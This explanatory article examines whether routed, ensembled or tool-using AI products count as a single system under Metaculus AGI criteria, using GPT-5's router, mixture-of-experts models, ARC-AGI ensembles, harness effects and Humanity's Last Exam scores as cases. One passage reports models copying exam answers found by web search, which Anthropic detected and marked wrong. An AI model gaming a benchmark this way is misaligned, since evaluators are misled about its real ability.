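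OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety document for the release, lists the product's models under separate names and gives their predecessors. The fast model, gpt-5-main, succeeded GPT-4o, and the reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking, succeeded o3. OpenAI had offered these two lines of models side by side, and GPT-5 put them under one name and in one interface. Their abilities still differed. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, gpt-5-thinking got 55% right without web access, gpt-5-main got 46%, and a smaller version, gpt-5-thinking-mini, got 22%.

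### How GPT-5's router worked

Suppose a student asks ChatGPT for the capital of Peru, then types "think hard about this: where does my proof go wrong?" The router picks a model based on the type of conversation, the complexity of the request, whether the answer will need tools, and any explicit sign of the user's intent. The first question would probably go to gpt-5-main and the second to gpt-5-thinking, since OpenAI gives "think hard about this" as an example of explicit intent. Once the student reaches a usage limit, a mini version of each model handles the remaining questions.

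OpenAI kept training the router on signals from real use, including when users switched models by hand, which responses they preferred, and how often the answers were measurably correct. If many students got a fast answer about a proof and then switched to the reasoning model, the router could learn to send similar questions there from the start. But preference can conflict with correctness when someone prefers a quick answer to a better one. *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence*, a news analysis of the launch, lists the router's architecture among the details that OpenAI did not disclose.

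When the model changes partway through a chat, the student still sees one continuous conversation. Two networks with different weights can't normally use each other's internal numbers, so the new model has to receive the earlier messages as text. ChatGPT conversations can similarly continue after the model that started them is retired. The software developer Willison (2025) recorded that old chats with GPT-4o would open in GPT-5, and old chats with o3 in GPT-5 Thinking.

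The launch announcement doesn't specify whether the fast model receives the private reasoning that gpt-5-thinking produces before it answers. If the fast model receives only the visible answer and the student asks why the fourth step was necessary, it has to work out a reason itself. That reason may be correct but different from the one gpt-5-thinking used.

### From a router to a slider

At the launch, OpenAI planned to integrate the fast and slow abilities into a single model "in the near future". Before that happened, on 11 December 2025, it ended the router's automatic switching to reasoning models for people on the free plan and on Go, its cheapest subscription. These users got GPT-5.2 Instant by default and had to select a reasoning model themselves.

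Reports differ on why OpenAI removed the model router for free ChatGPT users. Storyboard18's *ChatGPT free users shifted to GPT-5.2 Instant* (2025) reports that OpenAI said it wanted to give users more control, while Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* attributes the change to cost. *OpenAI Rolls Back Model Router for Free ChatGPT Users* (2025) reports that the router had raised free users' use of reasoning models from under 1% to 7% in four months. Daily use of ChatGPT had suffered because people cared more about speed than answer quality. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* argues that OpenAI should have taught people that slower answers are often better.

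Paying users kept the router for longer. In March 2026, OpenAI turned it into an option called "Auto-switch to Thinking", according to *Updates to the model picker in ChatGPT* (2026). In August, OpenAI's *Improving GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) said that one model now produced both instant answers and deeper reasoning for Plus and Pro subscribers, who could use a slider to set how much it reasoned. Automatic switching from Instant to Thinking ended for those plans on 14 September, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026). Free users have a "Think" button, which The Decoder says makes their smaller model reason for longer instead of switching to a stronger one.

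After about a year, OpenAI had largely carried out its plan to merge the models. When a subscriber asked for more thinking, the same network now did more computation, so for ordinary chats the question of whether a router makes the product more than one system mostly no longer arose.

ChatGPT still contains several models. In October 2026, chats on the free and Go plans use GPT-6 Luna, chats on most paid plans use GPT-6 Sol, and the "Pro" reasoning option uses GPT-6 Astra. The user's subscription and menu choices now mostly determine which model is used, but ChatGPT can still switch models automatically for safety, and ChatGPT Voice can call on a second model for harder questions. Since 16 October, GPT-6 Pro has also been able to run several agents on different parts of one task. Anyone who claims that "ChatGPT" has met a single-system milestone would therefore need to specify the plan and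 the mode.

### Inside a mixture of experts

A mixture of experts also has a component called a router, but this one works inside a single network. In the "token choice" design that *Mixture of Experts in Large Language Models* (2025) describes, the router at each layer scores the experts for the current token x and sends the token to the k experts with the highest scores. The layer then adds up their outputs, with a weight g for each expert E:

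y = g₁(x)E₁(x) + … + gₖ(x)Eₖ(x)

Mixtral, which Mistral AI released in 2023, has eight experts in each layer, and a router chooses two of them anew for each token. There are 28 possible pairs in each layer, so a token that passes through five layers has over 17 million possible routes (28⁵).

Despite their name, the experts in a mixture of experts do not always specialise in different subjects, such as chemistry or law. *OLMoE* (2024), a paper on another open model of this kind, counted how often text from different fields reached each expert. Mixtral uses two of its eight experts for each token, so a router that ignored the field would send each expert 25% of the tokens from every field. Mixtral's figures were close to that at all layers. OLMoE, which uses eight of 64 experts, did show specialisation by field. The paper suggests that Mixtral's experts contain similar knowledge because its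 developers built them from an existing ordinary model.

Later work found less intuitive kinds of specialisation. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, examined three models on the 57 subjects of MMLU. A small "standing committee" of experts received most of the routing whatever the subject, and seemed to handle syntax and the structure of reasoning, while experts outside the committee handled knowledge of particular fields. *RouterInterp* (2026) studied gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, and found that an expert typically responds to a set of narrow, largely unrelated topics.

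Even an expert that handled only chemistry would be just one piece of a layer, not a chemistry program. The case would be less clear if the router made one choice for a whole request, as it does in some designs, whose experts tend to group by topic. Such a network might send an exam page to one set of experts and a story to another, much as a product router would. It would still differ from a product that routes between models, because engineers train its experts and router together, and the experts usually share the rest of the network.

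### Choosing a model for each question

Researchers judge a router over separate models by its accuracy and its cost. *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided* (2026), which examines six commercial routers, defines both as averages over a set of queries Q. If the router picks model r(j) for query j, then

Accuracy = (1/|Q|) Σ y(r(j), j)

Cost = (1/|Q|) Σ c(r(j), j)

where y is the mark for that model's answer and c is what the answer cost. The paper also describes a router that picks between two models at random. Its expected accuracy and cost always fall on a straight line between the two models, so a useful router has to do better than that line.

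RouterBench, a 2024 collection, stores the answers of 11 models to 36,497 queries, so researchers can score a router by looking up the answers of the models it picks. According to *Near-Optimal Online Deployment and Routing for Streaming LLMs* (2025), claude-instant-v1 averaged 59.0% at 0.12 cents a query, and claude-v1 averaged 64.8% at 0.59 cents. Choosing between them by coin toss for each query would average 61.9% at about 0.36 cents. A router with the same average cost has learned something useful about the queries only if it scores more than 61.9%.

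Routing helps most when the models fail on different questions. In an invented example, a cheap model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly at 1 cent each. A strong model answers 90 correctly at 10 cents each, including 24 of the 30 that the cheap one misses. A perfect router would send only those 30 to the strong model.

Correct answers: 70 + 24 = 94

Average cost: (70 × 1 + 30 × 10) / 100 = 3.7 cents

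Sending a random 30% of the questions to the strong model would cost the same but give only about 76 correct answers. The perfect router also gets more correct answers than the strong model's 90, so the two models together can reach a pass mark that neither reaches alone.

Real routers can only predict which model will be right. *RouterArena* (2025) compared 12 routers and found that none was best overall. The commercial routers tended to be more accurate but much more expensive, and routers in general made too little use of cheap models on questions where one would have been appropriate. *LLMRouterBench* (2026), which covers nine published methods and the commercial service OpenRouter, separates methods designed only to get the best answers from those also designed to save money.

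These benchmarks mostly test routers that choose between general models. In RouterBench, every model has answered every query, including questions on mathematics, coding and common sense. A router that chooses between a chess engine and a speech recogniser would need a different kind of test, because for most requests, only one of the two could produce an answer.

### A language model that assigns the work

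HuggingGPT, a research system from 2023, used ChatGPT to coordinate specialist models on Hugging Face, a website that hosts open models. If a user supplied a photograph of a boy and asked for a picture of a girl in the same pose, with a spoken description, ChatGPT would break the request into tasks and pick a model for each based on the models' descriptions. One model would extract the pose, another would draw the girl, a third would describe the new picture and a fourth would turn that description into speech. ChatGPT would then write a reply based on the results.

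A router usually sends the whole request to one model, whereas HuggingGPT used several for a single answer. ChatGPT also had a written record of each model's output, so it could explain which model did what. It couldn't explain how the pose model had found the boy's elbow, because it received only the finished result.

ChatGPT Voice has a milder version of this arrangement. A speech model, GPT-Live-1, handles the conversation. OpenAI says that since September 2026, Voice has been able to use GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra for searches and harder questions. Both are broad models and may well be more capable than GPT-Live-1.

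### Twenty-nine attempts and three judges

*Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes an ensemble that briefly led the ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to infer the rule that turns one grid of a pair into the other, then apply it to a new grid, and gets two guesses.

Land's system made up to 29 attempts at each puzzle with three models, all of which newer models have since replaced. In some attempts the model received the grids as text, and in some as a slightly distorted picture. In others it had to write a program that carried out the puzzle's rule.

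| Model | Text | Image | Code | Total attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 6 | 6 | 9 | 21 |
| Gemini 3 Preview | 1 | 4 | 2 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If the first eight attempts largely agreed, the system skipped the rest. Three copies of GPT-5.2 then acted as judges. Each read all the attempts and their reasoning, then gave two points to the most promising grid and one to the second most promising. The two grids with the most points became the system's guesses.

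Land wanted judges instead of a vote because the most common answer to a hard puzzle is often wrong. In one case, 12 attempts gave the same incorrect grid, eight gave another, and only one was right, and the judges selected it. On the 167 test grids in the public puzzles, the judges got seven more right than a majority vote would have. They could also build their own answer, which solved one grid that all 29 attempts had got wrong. The final total was 128 correct grids. For another 17, at least one attempt was correct but the judges did not select it.

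The system scored 72.9% on the puzzles ARC Prize withholds for official scoring, at $38.99 per puzzle. GPT-5.2 alone, at its highest reasoning setting, scored 52.9% at $1.90 per puzzle, so the system gained 20 points at about 20 times the cost. Land attributes part of that cost to failed requests, and his run on the public puzzles cost about half as much per puzzle.

Land submitted the system on 15 December 2025, and the official result came out on 3 February 2026. Later that month, an upgraded Gemini 3 Deep Think beat its score. Google's *Gemini 3 Deep Think* reports 84.6%, which ARC Prize verified. An earlier preview of Deep Think had scored 45.1%. Land had already written that newer models were narrowing the gap, and that an ensemble's lead over its best member would probably shrink as models improved. However, Deep Think was not in the ensemble, and Land's method might have scored higher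 still with stronger models.

Google calls Deep Think a "mode", and such modes can involve several lines of work at once, so this is also not a clean comparison between many models and one. OpenAI's gpt-5-thinking-pro, for example, is gpt-5-thinking with a setting that uses extra computing power in parallel. If Land had removed Gemini and Claude, his system would have used one set of weights to make 21 attempts and judge them, which is fairly close to what a company might sell as a single model's most thorough setting. It would also have lost some correct answers, because Claude was the only model to solve several of the puzzles from text.

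### Applying the two tests

The behaviour test is whether a system can discuss its own work, and the construction test is whether someone assembled it from parts specialised to the listed tasks. The table is based on the more natural reading of each test.

| Arrangement | Behaviour test | Construction test |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture of experts | Passes if the model can explain its answers | Passes |
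| Router over general models | Passes if the conversation travels with the request | Probably passes |
| Router over specialists for the listed tasks | Fails unless each specialist can explain itself or the product has a narrator | Fails |
| Language model that assigns work to specialists | Passes if the specialists report enough | Fails if the specialists do the listed tasks; unclear if they have broader jobs |
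| Land's ensemble | Passes, since the judges explain their choices | The parts pass, but the whole solves one kind of puzzle |

The tests disagree most clearly over a system in which a language model manages specialist models. The language model can describe the specialists' work, so the system can pass the behaviour test even if a separate program does each task on the Metaculus list. HuggingGPT is harder to classify because its specialists do jobs that many different requests might need, such as finding a pose or describing a picture, and the Metaculus wording is vague about parts with general jobs.

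The models in Land's ensemble are general, unlike those in a bundle of specialists, and each attempts the whole puzzle. But Land wrote the prompts and chose the mix of attempts for ARC puzzles, so the ensemble isn't the "single system applicable to many problems" that the Metaculus clause was meant to require. The same method could, however, be adapted to an exam.

The behaviour test is circular for GPT-5, because someone has to draw the boundary of the system before applying it. Suppose gpt-5-thinking solves an exam question and gpt-5-main explains the solution. If the product is one system, it has explained its own answer and passes, but if the models are two systems, one has only explained the other's answer. The construction test is more useful here. OpenAI built both models to handle conversation, writing and mathematics, and separated them by speed and depth rather than subject, so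 the product doesn't look like a set of sub-systems for particular tasks.

### Generalists and specialists behind the same router

A router over general models fails differently from a router over specialists, even though the two can have the same diagram. If GPT-5's router sends a factual question to gpt-5-main by mistake, the chance of a correct answer falls from roughly 55% to 46%, going by the SimpleQA scores. If a router sends an exam question to a program that only plays Montezuma's Revenge, the program can't answer it at all. GPT-5's router therefore mainly affects quality, speed and cost, while a router over specialists determines whether the product can do the task. Either of GPT-5's main models could also attempt a kind of question nobody planned for, which a fixed set of specialists can't do however good the router is.

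The simplest way to tell the two apart is to test each model on every criterion without the router. If one model meets them all, it satisfies the single-system requirement, and nobody needs to decide whether the product does. This was possible with GPT-5 because paying users could select the reasoning model directly and developers could reach it through OpenAI's API. A company that wanted to claim a milestone could avoid most of the argument by running every test on one model.

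A product is harder to classify when each of its general models fails a different criterion. Suppose a reasoning model passes the mathematics exam but pauses so long in conversation that judges recognise it as a machine, while a fast model passes the Turing test but fails the exam. With a router, the product could meet both criteria, though neither model does. On these criteria the models complement each other as specialists would, although their developers built both for general use. The product would probably pass the construction test, which excludes parts specialised to the tasks, because a general model that fails one task is not specialised. Someone who takes "single system" to mean one set of weights would reject the product and would have to wait for one model that responds quickly enough for the conversation and reasons carefully enough for the exam.

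## Do tools, code interpreters and retrieval break the unity of a system?

A router sends each request to one of several models, and that model answers it. With a tool call, the same model reads the request and writes the answer, but the tool does some of the work in between. That work can be a single multiplication or the entire solution, so "one model with tools" can describe a clearly single system or something close to a bundle of separate ones.

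### From a calculator to a specialist the model trained

Suppose an exam question is how much money 3,847 tickets bring in at $26 each. The model has to identify the operation as multiplication and pick out the two numbers, and a calculator then returns 100,022. Students may also use a calculator on the SAT's math section, so the tool gives the model nothing that human test-takers lack.

A code interpreter can do much more, but only by following the model's instructions. To find how many three-digit numbers have digits that add up to 10, the model might write a program that checks every number from 100 to 999 and counts the matches. The interpreter runs it and returns 54. If the model had mistakenly stopped the program at 900, the result would have been 52. The model supplies the method, including any mistakes, and the interpreter carries it out quickly and accurately.

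Even a small model can do well with a code interpreter. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Milestone Prize #1* (2026) describes the winner of a competition on unfamiliar games, a small open language model that plays by writing and running Python code.

Retrieval supplies facts instead of carrying out steps. If a question depends on a recent court ruling, the model writes a search query, decides which of the returned passages matter and fits the ruling into its argument. The model doesn't supply the ruling itself. In some products, the harness fetches passages before the model starts work, so the model doesn't choose the query either.

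Calling a ready-made specialist tool can leave the model with very little to do. To find the best move in a chess game, for example, the model only has to describe the position to a chess engine and pass on the reply. With the engine, a model that plays chess badly would beat every human player.

But the same kind of call can be a small part of a larger job. AlphaFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. If the criterion is to predict that shape, AlphaFold meets it and the model only passes on the result. To meet a criterion of planning an experiment, the model would still have to choose which protein to examine, how far to trust the prediction and what to test next. Whether a specialist system undermines a claim to have met a criterion therefore depends on whether it does the whole listed task or only one step.

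Finally, the model could train a specialist itself. In the earlier example, a general model spends its 100 hours of Montezuma's Revenge producing a small program to play the game. The program has a skill that the model's weights lack, but the model chose the method, wrote the training code and checked the result, and nobody had to supply the skill from outside.

| Tool | What the model contributes | If someone removes the tool |
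|---|---|---|
| Calculator | The choice of operation and numbers | The model does the sum by hand |
| Code interpreter | The whole method | The model works through the method by hand, if it is short enough |
| Retrieval | The query, the reading and the judgement | The model falls back on what its weights contain |
| Ready-made specialist | A description of the problem, and a report of the answer | The skill is gone |
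| Specialist the model trained | The method, the training code and the checks | The model can train another, given time |

### One call from request to result

Suppose a user uploads a photograph of a chessboard and asks for White's best move and the reason for it. The model converts the picture into a line of text that gives the position of every piece. It then writes a request that names a chess engine, includes the position and sets a ten-second limit.

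The network then stops producing tokens. The harness reads the request, checks its format and starts the engine, which receives the position but not the photograph or the user's question. The engine examines millions of positions and returns a short result giving a move, rook to e8, and an advantage worth about two pawns. The harness adds this text to the model's context, and the model continues writing from there.

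The context now contains the request and the result, but nothing from the ten seconds in between. The model can correctly report that it used an engine, what it sent and what came back. To explain why the move is good, it has to do its own analysis of the position. It might say the move is good because the rook attacks the king, when the engine chose the move because it wins a pawn twelve moves later.

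If the engine also returned the sequence of moves it predicted, the model could explain the twelve-move plan. When the model uses a code interpreter, it can explain every step because it wrote the program. When it uses a specialist network it trained, it can describe the training but may be unable to explain why the network chose a particular move.

The behaviour test in the Metaculus questions is hard to apply to tools. A model that calls an engine can discuss the answer and its use of the engine, which may be enough for a lenient judge. A strict judge would want the model to explain how the engine actually reached the answer. But a network's explanation of its own answer may not match the computation that produced it either, so the strict standard would also exclude many models that use no tools.

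### Capability contortions

Tools can also hide the fact that a model lacks an ability. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "capability contortion", where a system uses a strength in one area to make up for a serious weakness in another. Their main examples concern memory, which accounts for three of the ten abilities in their AGI score. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored 0 out of 10 for long-term storage and 4 for long-term retrieval. For working memory, GPT-4 scored 2 and GPT-5 scored 4.

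The storage tests include remembering the name of someone the system met yesterday, or using a new balance sheet format discussed earlier in the week. The four points for retrieval all came from fluency tasks, such as listing many uses for a pencil. Neither model scored any points for avoiding invented facts.

One contortion is to use a very long context in place of long-term storage. A programmer can load an entire codebase into the context at the start of every session, and the model's answers will seem to draw on stored knowledge of the project. Hendrycks and colleagues object that this is expensive, can overload the model's attention and doesn't scale to tasks that build up context over days or weeks.

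Retrieval hides two weaknesses. The model can't reliably recall the facts in its weights, so it looks them up. It also has no lasting record of its experience that it can update. A search of a company's documents might find last year's budget, but not what the model learned on Tuesday about the finance director's preferences, unless someone wrote it down.

Lencevicius (2026), in *When the Harness Decides Success*, tested when looking something up can replace remembering it. In each task, GPT-6 Luna, a low-cost model, was given a fact early on and later needed it to choose between ten options. When the harness had dropped the early part of the conversation by then, the model got all 200 tasks right if it could look the fact up again. If it couldn't, it got 15 right, slightly fewer than the 20 expected from guessing. With the full conversation available, it got all 200 right whether or not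 it could look the fact up.

A second model, Claude Haiku 5.5, also got all 200 right when it could look the fact up. When it couldn't, it scored zero because it gave no answer instead of guessing. The tasks were artificial, but they separate the two weaknesses well, since retrieval helped only when the fact was still stored somewhere.

As a possible remedy, Hendrycks and colleagues suggest a module that continually adjusts the model's weights in response to experience, for example through a small set of additional weights. They therefore object to the system's missing ability rather than to extra parts, and a single network with no tools could lack that ability too.

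### People use notebooks too

An obvious reply is that people also rely on notes and instruments. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers gave a well-known version of this argument in *The Extended Mind* (1998). Their character Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes the information he needs in a notebook he always carries. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address there. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook plays the same role for Otto that memory plays for other people, and should count as part of his mind.

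If that is right, a model's notes can be part of the system in the same way. Astra's notes in Codex are a reasonable candidate, since the model wrote them itself and they stay available throughout a long task. According to OpenAI, repeated summaries can lose details about why a fix failed, and the notes preserve those details. A web page the model has never seen is a much worse candidate, because reading it is more like asking a stranger for directions.

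The comparison is a good defence of unity, since Otto with his notebook is one person, but a weaker defence of ability. Most people who lose their diary can still remember yesterday, because their notes add to a memory that already works. GPT-4 and GPT-5 scored zero for keeping new information, so notes replaced a memory system they lacked. The models are more like Otto, whose memory a doctor would still call impaired.

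Exam rules often allow a calculator but not a phone call to an expert, and a chess player who gets moves from an engine is cheating even if they understand every move. By these standards, people get credit for work they do with a calculator or notebook, but not for a task that a specialist does entirely for them. Morris and colleagues ask whether the humans in a comparison should have tools too. This matters because a system with a search engine has an unfair advantage over a person without one.

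### GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 provides the clearest measurement of how much a harness can affect a system's score. Its games come without instructions, and a system scores well by completing levels in few actions compared with people. In September 2026, ARC Prize reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with its Standard harness and 99.9% with its Provider Adapter harness.

With the Standard harness, the model receives a text record of the game and of its own visible replies. The harness discards the model's private reasoning before each reply and drops the oldest part of the record when the context fills up. The instructions include a one-sentence invitation to repeat any information needed later. The Provider Adapter uses memory features that AI companies build for their own models. For Astra, it kept the private reasoning from one request to the next and summarised older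 material (compaction) instead of dropping it.

A model might work out on move 30 that touching a blue tile reverses the controls. With the Standard harness, it has to write this rule in its visible reply, and write it again before the first note drops out of the record, or it will have to rediscover it. With the Provider Adapter, its earlier reasoning is still available, and a good summary would preserve the rule later.

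| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores come from different reasoning settings. The gap is 45 points at the high setting and 36 at the max setting. The 99.9% run also cost less than the 62.7% run ($18,817 versus $26,098).

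An odd result in the table also suggests that memory was the problem. With the Standard harness, Astra did better with no reasoning than with low reasoning. Without private reasoning, it may have done more of its thinking in the visible replies, which the harness kept. This is only a guess, because ARC Prize doesn't explain the result.

Lencevicius examined the causes of the gap using a different model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, on four of the games. The Provider Adapter scored 63 points higher than the Standard harness. Summarising old turns instead of dropping them recovered about 27 of those points. Adding the invitation to take notes raised this to about 54, even though the harness still discarded the private reasoning. Combining summaries with preserved reasoning, without the invitation, recovered all 63. With one run per game, these figures are rough, but they suggest that written notes can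 provide much of the benefit of preserved reasoning.

ARC Prize uses the Standard score to compare models from different companies, because every model gets the same minimal interface. It also believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. The Provider Adapter is meant to show how well a model does with the features its developer designed.

OpenAI had argued for the second approach in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that turning on retained reasoning and compaction raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI trains its models to work with these settings and uses them in its products. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that comparisons are fairer under a standard approach without provider-specific settings. Both positions are reasonable, because buyers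 want to know what the product can do and researchers comparing models want identical conditions.

Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9%, from the Provider Adapter, with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, from the Standard harness. TNW admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own coverage did this. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement over 7.8%. By November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed four newer models above 97%, but the same column contains Astra's score from the Provider Adapter and GPT-5.6's from the Standard harness, so readers have to check which harness produced each number.

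Neither harness gives Astra a second specialist system. ARC Prize's policy is to test without extra tools, such as code execution and web search, by default and to declare any exceptions. According to its instructions for running the benchmark, the software accepts one game action per reply. OpenAI's post doesn't specify which model writes the summaries, but they only summarize past moves and don't play the game.

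Astra's two scores therefore both measure one model with a harness, so comparing them doesn't compare one system with several. The harness mainly changes what the model can remember. Someone who wants to credit only the weights would still have to choose a harness, because a network can't play a game until software shows it the screen and carries out its moves.

### Who built the tool, and when

A harness designed for a particular game differs from a general-purpose tool. The Decoder reports that in tests with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar ARC-AGI-3 game with a hand-crafted harness and 0% on an unfamiliar one. The high score reflected the designers' understanding of that game at least as much as the model's ability. According to Noqta, a technology blog, François Chollet would ban harnesses "custom-made to solve the benchmark" but allow general-purpose settings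 that every customer can use.

Chollet's rule covers what people supply to a model but does not address what the model may build for itself. ARC Prize also tested Astra in PRO-LONG, a harness in which the model could write and run code. In a maze game with guards, Astra first wrote a program to find routes, then added programs to handle combat, predict the guards' movements, and check its predictions against the game. These tools were specialised, but Astra wrote them after encountering the problem, so they are evidence of a general ability to make tools.

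ARC Prize cautions that PRO-LONG results reflect the model and its tools together, and that its human testers had no code interpreter or scratch pad. This difference makes the comparison with people less fair, but Astra is still a single system because one model chose, wrote and used the tools.

Models don't always build good harnesses for themselves. In *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?*, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026) asked leading models to build a complete harness for ARC-AGI-3, play five games with it and then revise the code twice. Results across 27 attempts ranged from zero to nearly perfect. Even when a harness performed strongly, its revisions didn't reliably carry over to new games or preserve what had worked. Karten's *Continual Harness* describes a harness that lets the model save memories, write reusable skills and rewrite its own instructions during play.

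A general tool can also come with a lot of human guidance. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) separates access to tools from the organisation and control of their use. Suppose people give a model a code interpreter and tell it to explore for 50 moves, draw a map and then search for the shortest route. The interpreter is general, but the plan contains someone's insight into maze games. Unless the model would have come up with that plan anyway, a person has solved part of the problem for it.

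A model can choose a tool without having the skill that the tool provides. If a model with internet access finds a chess engine, installs it and uses it to win a game, it has shown resourcefulness and some skill with computers, but not that it can play chess. A question writer who wants to reward resourcefulness could accept this, but the criterion would then no longer distinguish between playing chess well and getting another program to do it.

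Specialised tools often matter less than expected once a model has a good general one. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) compares three models on 642 programming tasks with three harnesses. One harness had only a command line, and the other two added special tools for reading, searching and editing files. Accuracy hardly changed across harnesses for two of the models, but the third scored 5.8 to 7.5 points lower with one of the harnesses that had special tools than with the other two.

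Memory may again help more than extra tools. *Harness Engineering* (2026) reports an experiment by Lin and colleagues on another programming benchmark, in which long-term memory added 5.6 points and tools added 3.3. That harness also began with only a command line, so the 3.3 points measure the gain from adding further tools, not from having any at all.

### Taking the tools away

The simplest check is to run the same test with and without the tools. Several developers have published both scores for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult questions from many academic fields. The Claude Mythos Preview figures come from *Humanity’s Last Exam*, a page that reproduces part of Anthropic's documentation. LLM Reference's *HLE With Tools* provides those for DeepSeek V4 Pro, and Wizwand's *Reasoning & General on HLE* provides the rest. All the figures are from 2026, and the last column shows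 the score without tools divided by the score with them.

| Model | Without tools | With tools | Share that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8% | 64.7% | 88% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (August version) | 42.7% | 60.0% | 71% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 31.5% | 51.8% | 61% |
| GLM-5 | 30.5% | 50.4% | 61% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 25.1% | 40.8% | 62% |
| GLM-4.7 | 24.8% | 42.8% | 58% |

DeepSeek V4 Pro and Mythos Preview are less than five points apart with tools and 14 points apart without them. Someone who saw only the scores with tools would think the two models were much more alike than they are. Readers are often in this position because developers sometimes publish only the score with tools. OpenAI's launch table for Astra, for example, gives 57.2% with tools and no score without them.

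The percentages are only a rough guide to what each model contributes. Developers provide different tools, and the scores in the table may not all cover the same set of questions. Mythos Preview had web search, code execution and compaction, so its eight-point gain combines help with facts, calculation and memory. The gain also depends on how well the model uses its tools, so a weaker model might gain less from the same search engine.

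Web search creates another problem because a model may find the exam's answers instead of working them out. For the Mythos Preview test, Anthropic blocked known sources that discuss the exam, had another model check the transcripts, and marked answers wrong when copying was confirmed. Anthropic (2026) also corrected Claude Opus 4.6's score with tools from 53.1% to 53.0% after a better check found three more cases of cheating.

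Whether tools matter to a milestone depends on its pass mark. Mythos Preview can reach 55% on its own, but it needs tools to reach 60%. The people who resolve the question therefore have to decide whether tools such as a search engine count as part of the system if the pass mark is 60%, but not if it is 55%.

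## How have people argued over whether a combined system counts?

Metaculus is not known to have ruled on the meaning of "unified." A ruling could be among the 565 comments that Anthony's question on weakly general AI had by late October 2025, but the administrators have had little reason to make one. Until a system meets the Atari criterion, no product can pass all four tests and make a ruling necessary. OpenAI also called GPT-5, which has a router, "unified." That might have started the argument anyway, but the published complaints were mostly about cost, speed and the quality of the answers.

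People have argued instead over neighbouring criteria, and over markets and bets with looser terms.

### What Metaculus has clarified

The Turing test in question 3479 has to be of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, which doesn't specify how hard the judges will try. Metaculus's administrators found in transcripts of past contests that judges had asked the chatbots Winograd schema questions, so they interpreted the criterion as an adversarial test with "reasonably well informed judges", not people with little or no knowledge of the field. The GPT-4.5 result in Mollick's tally came from five-minute conversations, so it is doubtful that it meets that standard.

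In one online discussion, a forecaster quoted this clarification and doubted that any system at the time could pass. Another was willing to bet that developers could bring an existing model up to median human performance with less than $100,000 of further training. In a separate discussion, someone pointed out that a mainstream chatbot, however capable, would reveal that it wasn't human by refusing to explain how to make chemical weapons. A company could presumably train a version that answers as a person would, but the question resolves only if someone builds it.

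The version that impersonates a person might then be different from the version that takes the exam. Matuschak, an independent software researcher, was confident that a specially fine-tuned GPT-4 could meet the first three criteria in question 3479. He thought it could probably play the game too, if it ran on a dedicated machine and used a single token for each press of the controls. A single fine-tuned version that met every criterion would have a good claim to be unified. The Metaculus clause doesn't address the case where a lab fine-tunes one copy of the model for conversation and another for the game, and the two sets of weights meet all the criteria only between them.

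Forecasters also argued over the old limit of fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data. One suggested using an exam written after the model's training data ended. Another replied that the limit was there "in black and white", and that they would be very upset to lose a long-range forecast because Metaculus had changed it. A Manifold trader objected that no lab would remove SAT questions from its training data just to satisfy Metaculus. Metaculus eventually dropped the limit, whether or not these arguments played a part. A forecaster who enters a late date because they read "unified" strictly therefore risks having that wording change too.

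The closest parallel to a dispute over "unified" is the disagreement about "from scratch" in another Metaculus question. That question asks when an AI could build a programming system that can write, from scratch, a deep-learning system for transcribing speech. Some commenters argue that AI can already do this. A coding model can download public recordings, write fewer than a hundred lines of standard training code and train a standard network. On another reading, "from scratch" requires a new kind of network, because the question's background section is about AI that designs improved versions of itself.

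In both cases, the literal wording is easier to satisfy than the author's apparent purpose. Metaculus's resolution criteria take precedence over background material, which favours the literal reading of "from scratch". But in question 3479, the sentence about systems "cobbled together" from specialised parts is in the definition itself, so a judge has better grounds for giving weight to its purpose.

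### ChatGPT with a robot

In *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, one trader bet on NO because of the Montezuma's Revenge and "unified system" requirements. Another claimed that AI had met every condition except the Turing test and "unification", which they called "somewhat subjective". Someone replied that nobody had solved Montezuma's Revenge to the required degree, but no one responded to the remark about unification.

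A third commenter asked whether weak AGI hadn't already arrived, since anyone could connect ChatGPT to a robot's controls and "have it self-reflect". The robot is part of the harder question, 5121. Someone who worked on language technology and lived with a roboticist disagreed, arguing that ChatGPT wouldn't know what works in a robot and so would learn little by reflecting on a failure. They added that small errors can ruin a physical movement, whereas many different sentences may answer the same question.

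This objection was about whether the combination would work, not whether it was a single system. If it did work, whether it counted as a single system would depend on which commands the robot accepts. If ChatGPT had to send commands like "move the left hand two centimetres", it would be assembling the model car itself. If it could just send "attach the front wheel", a specialist program in the robot would be doing much of the listed task.

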